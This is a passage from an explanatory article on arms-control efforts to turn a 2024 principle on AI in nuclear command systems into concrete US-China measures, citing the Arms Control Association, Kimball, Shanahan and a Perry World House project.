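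In July the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to apply the 2024 principle. In September Shanahan hoped that a coming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin turning that principle into concrete measures. Kimball wants binding rules, but governments that could not agree on a general treaty text in May are unlikely to accept inspections of their command systems soon.

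Perry World House is more hopeful, and has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It argues that rapid progress in AI is less of an obstacle than it seems, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. It also notes that much AI comes from companies whose testing standards are partly public, so governments could cite them without revealing classified programs. The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for launch equipment, which takes time to certify, than for the analysis software that Strategic Command already calls integral to its work.
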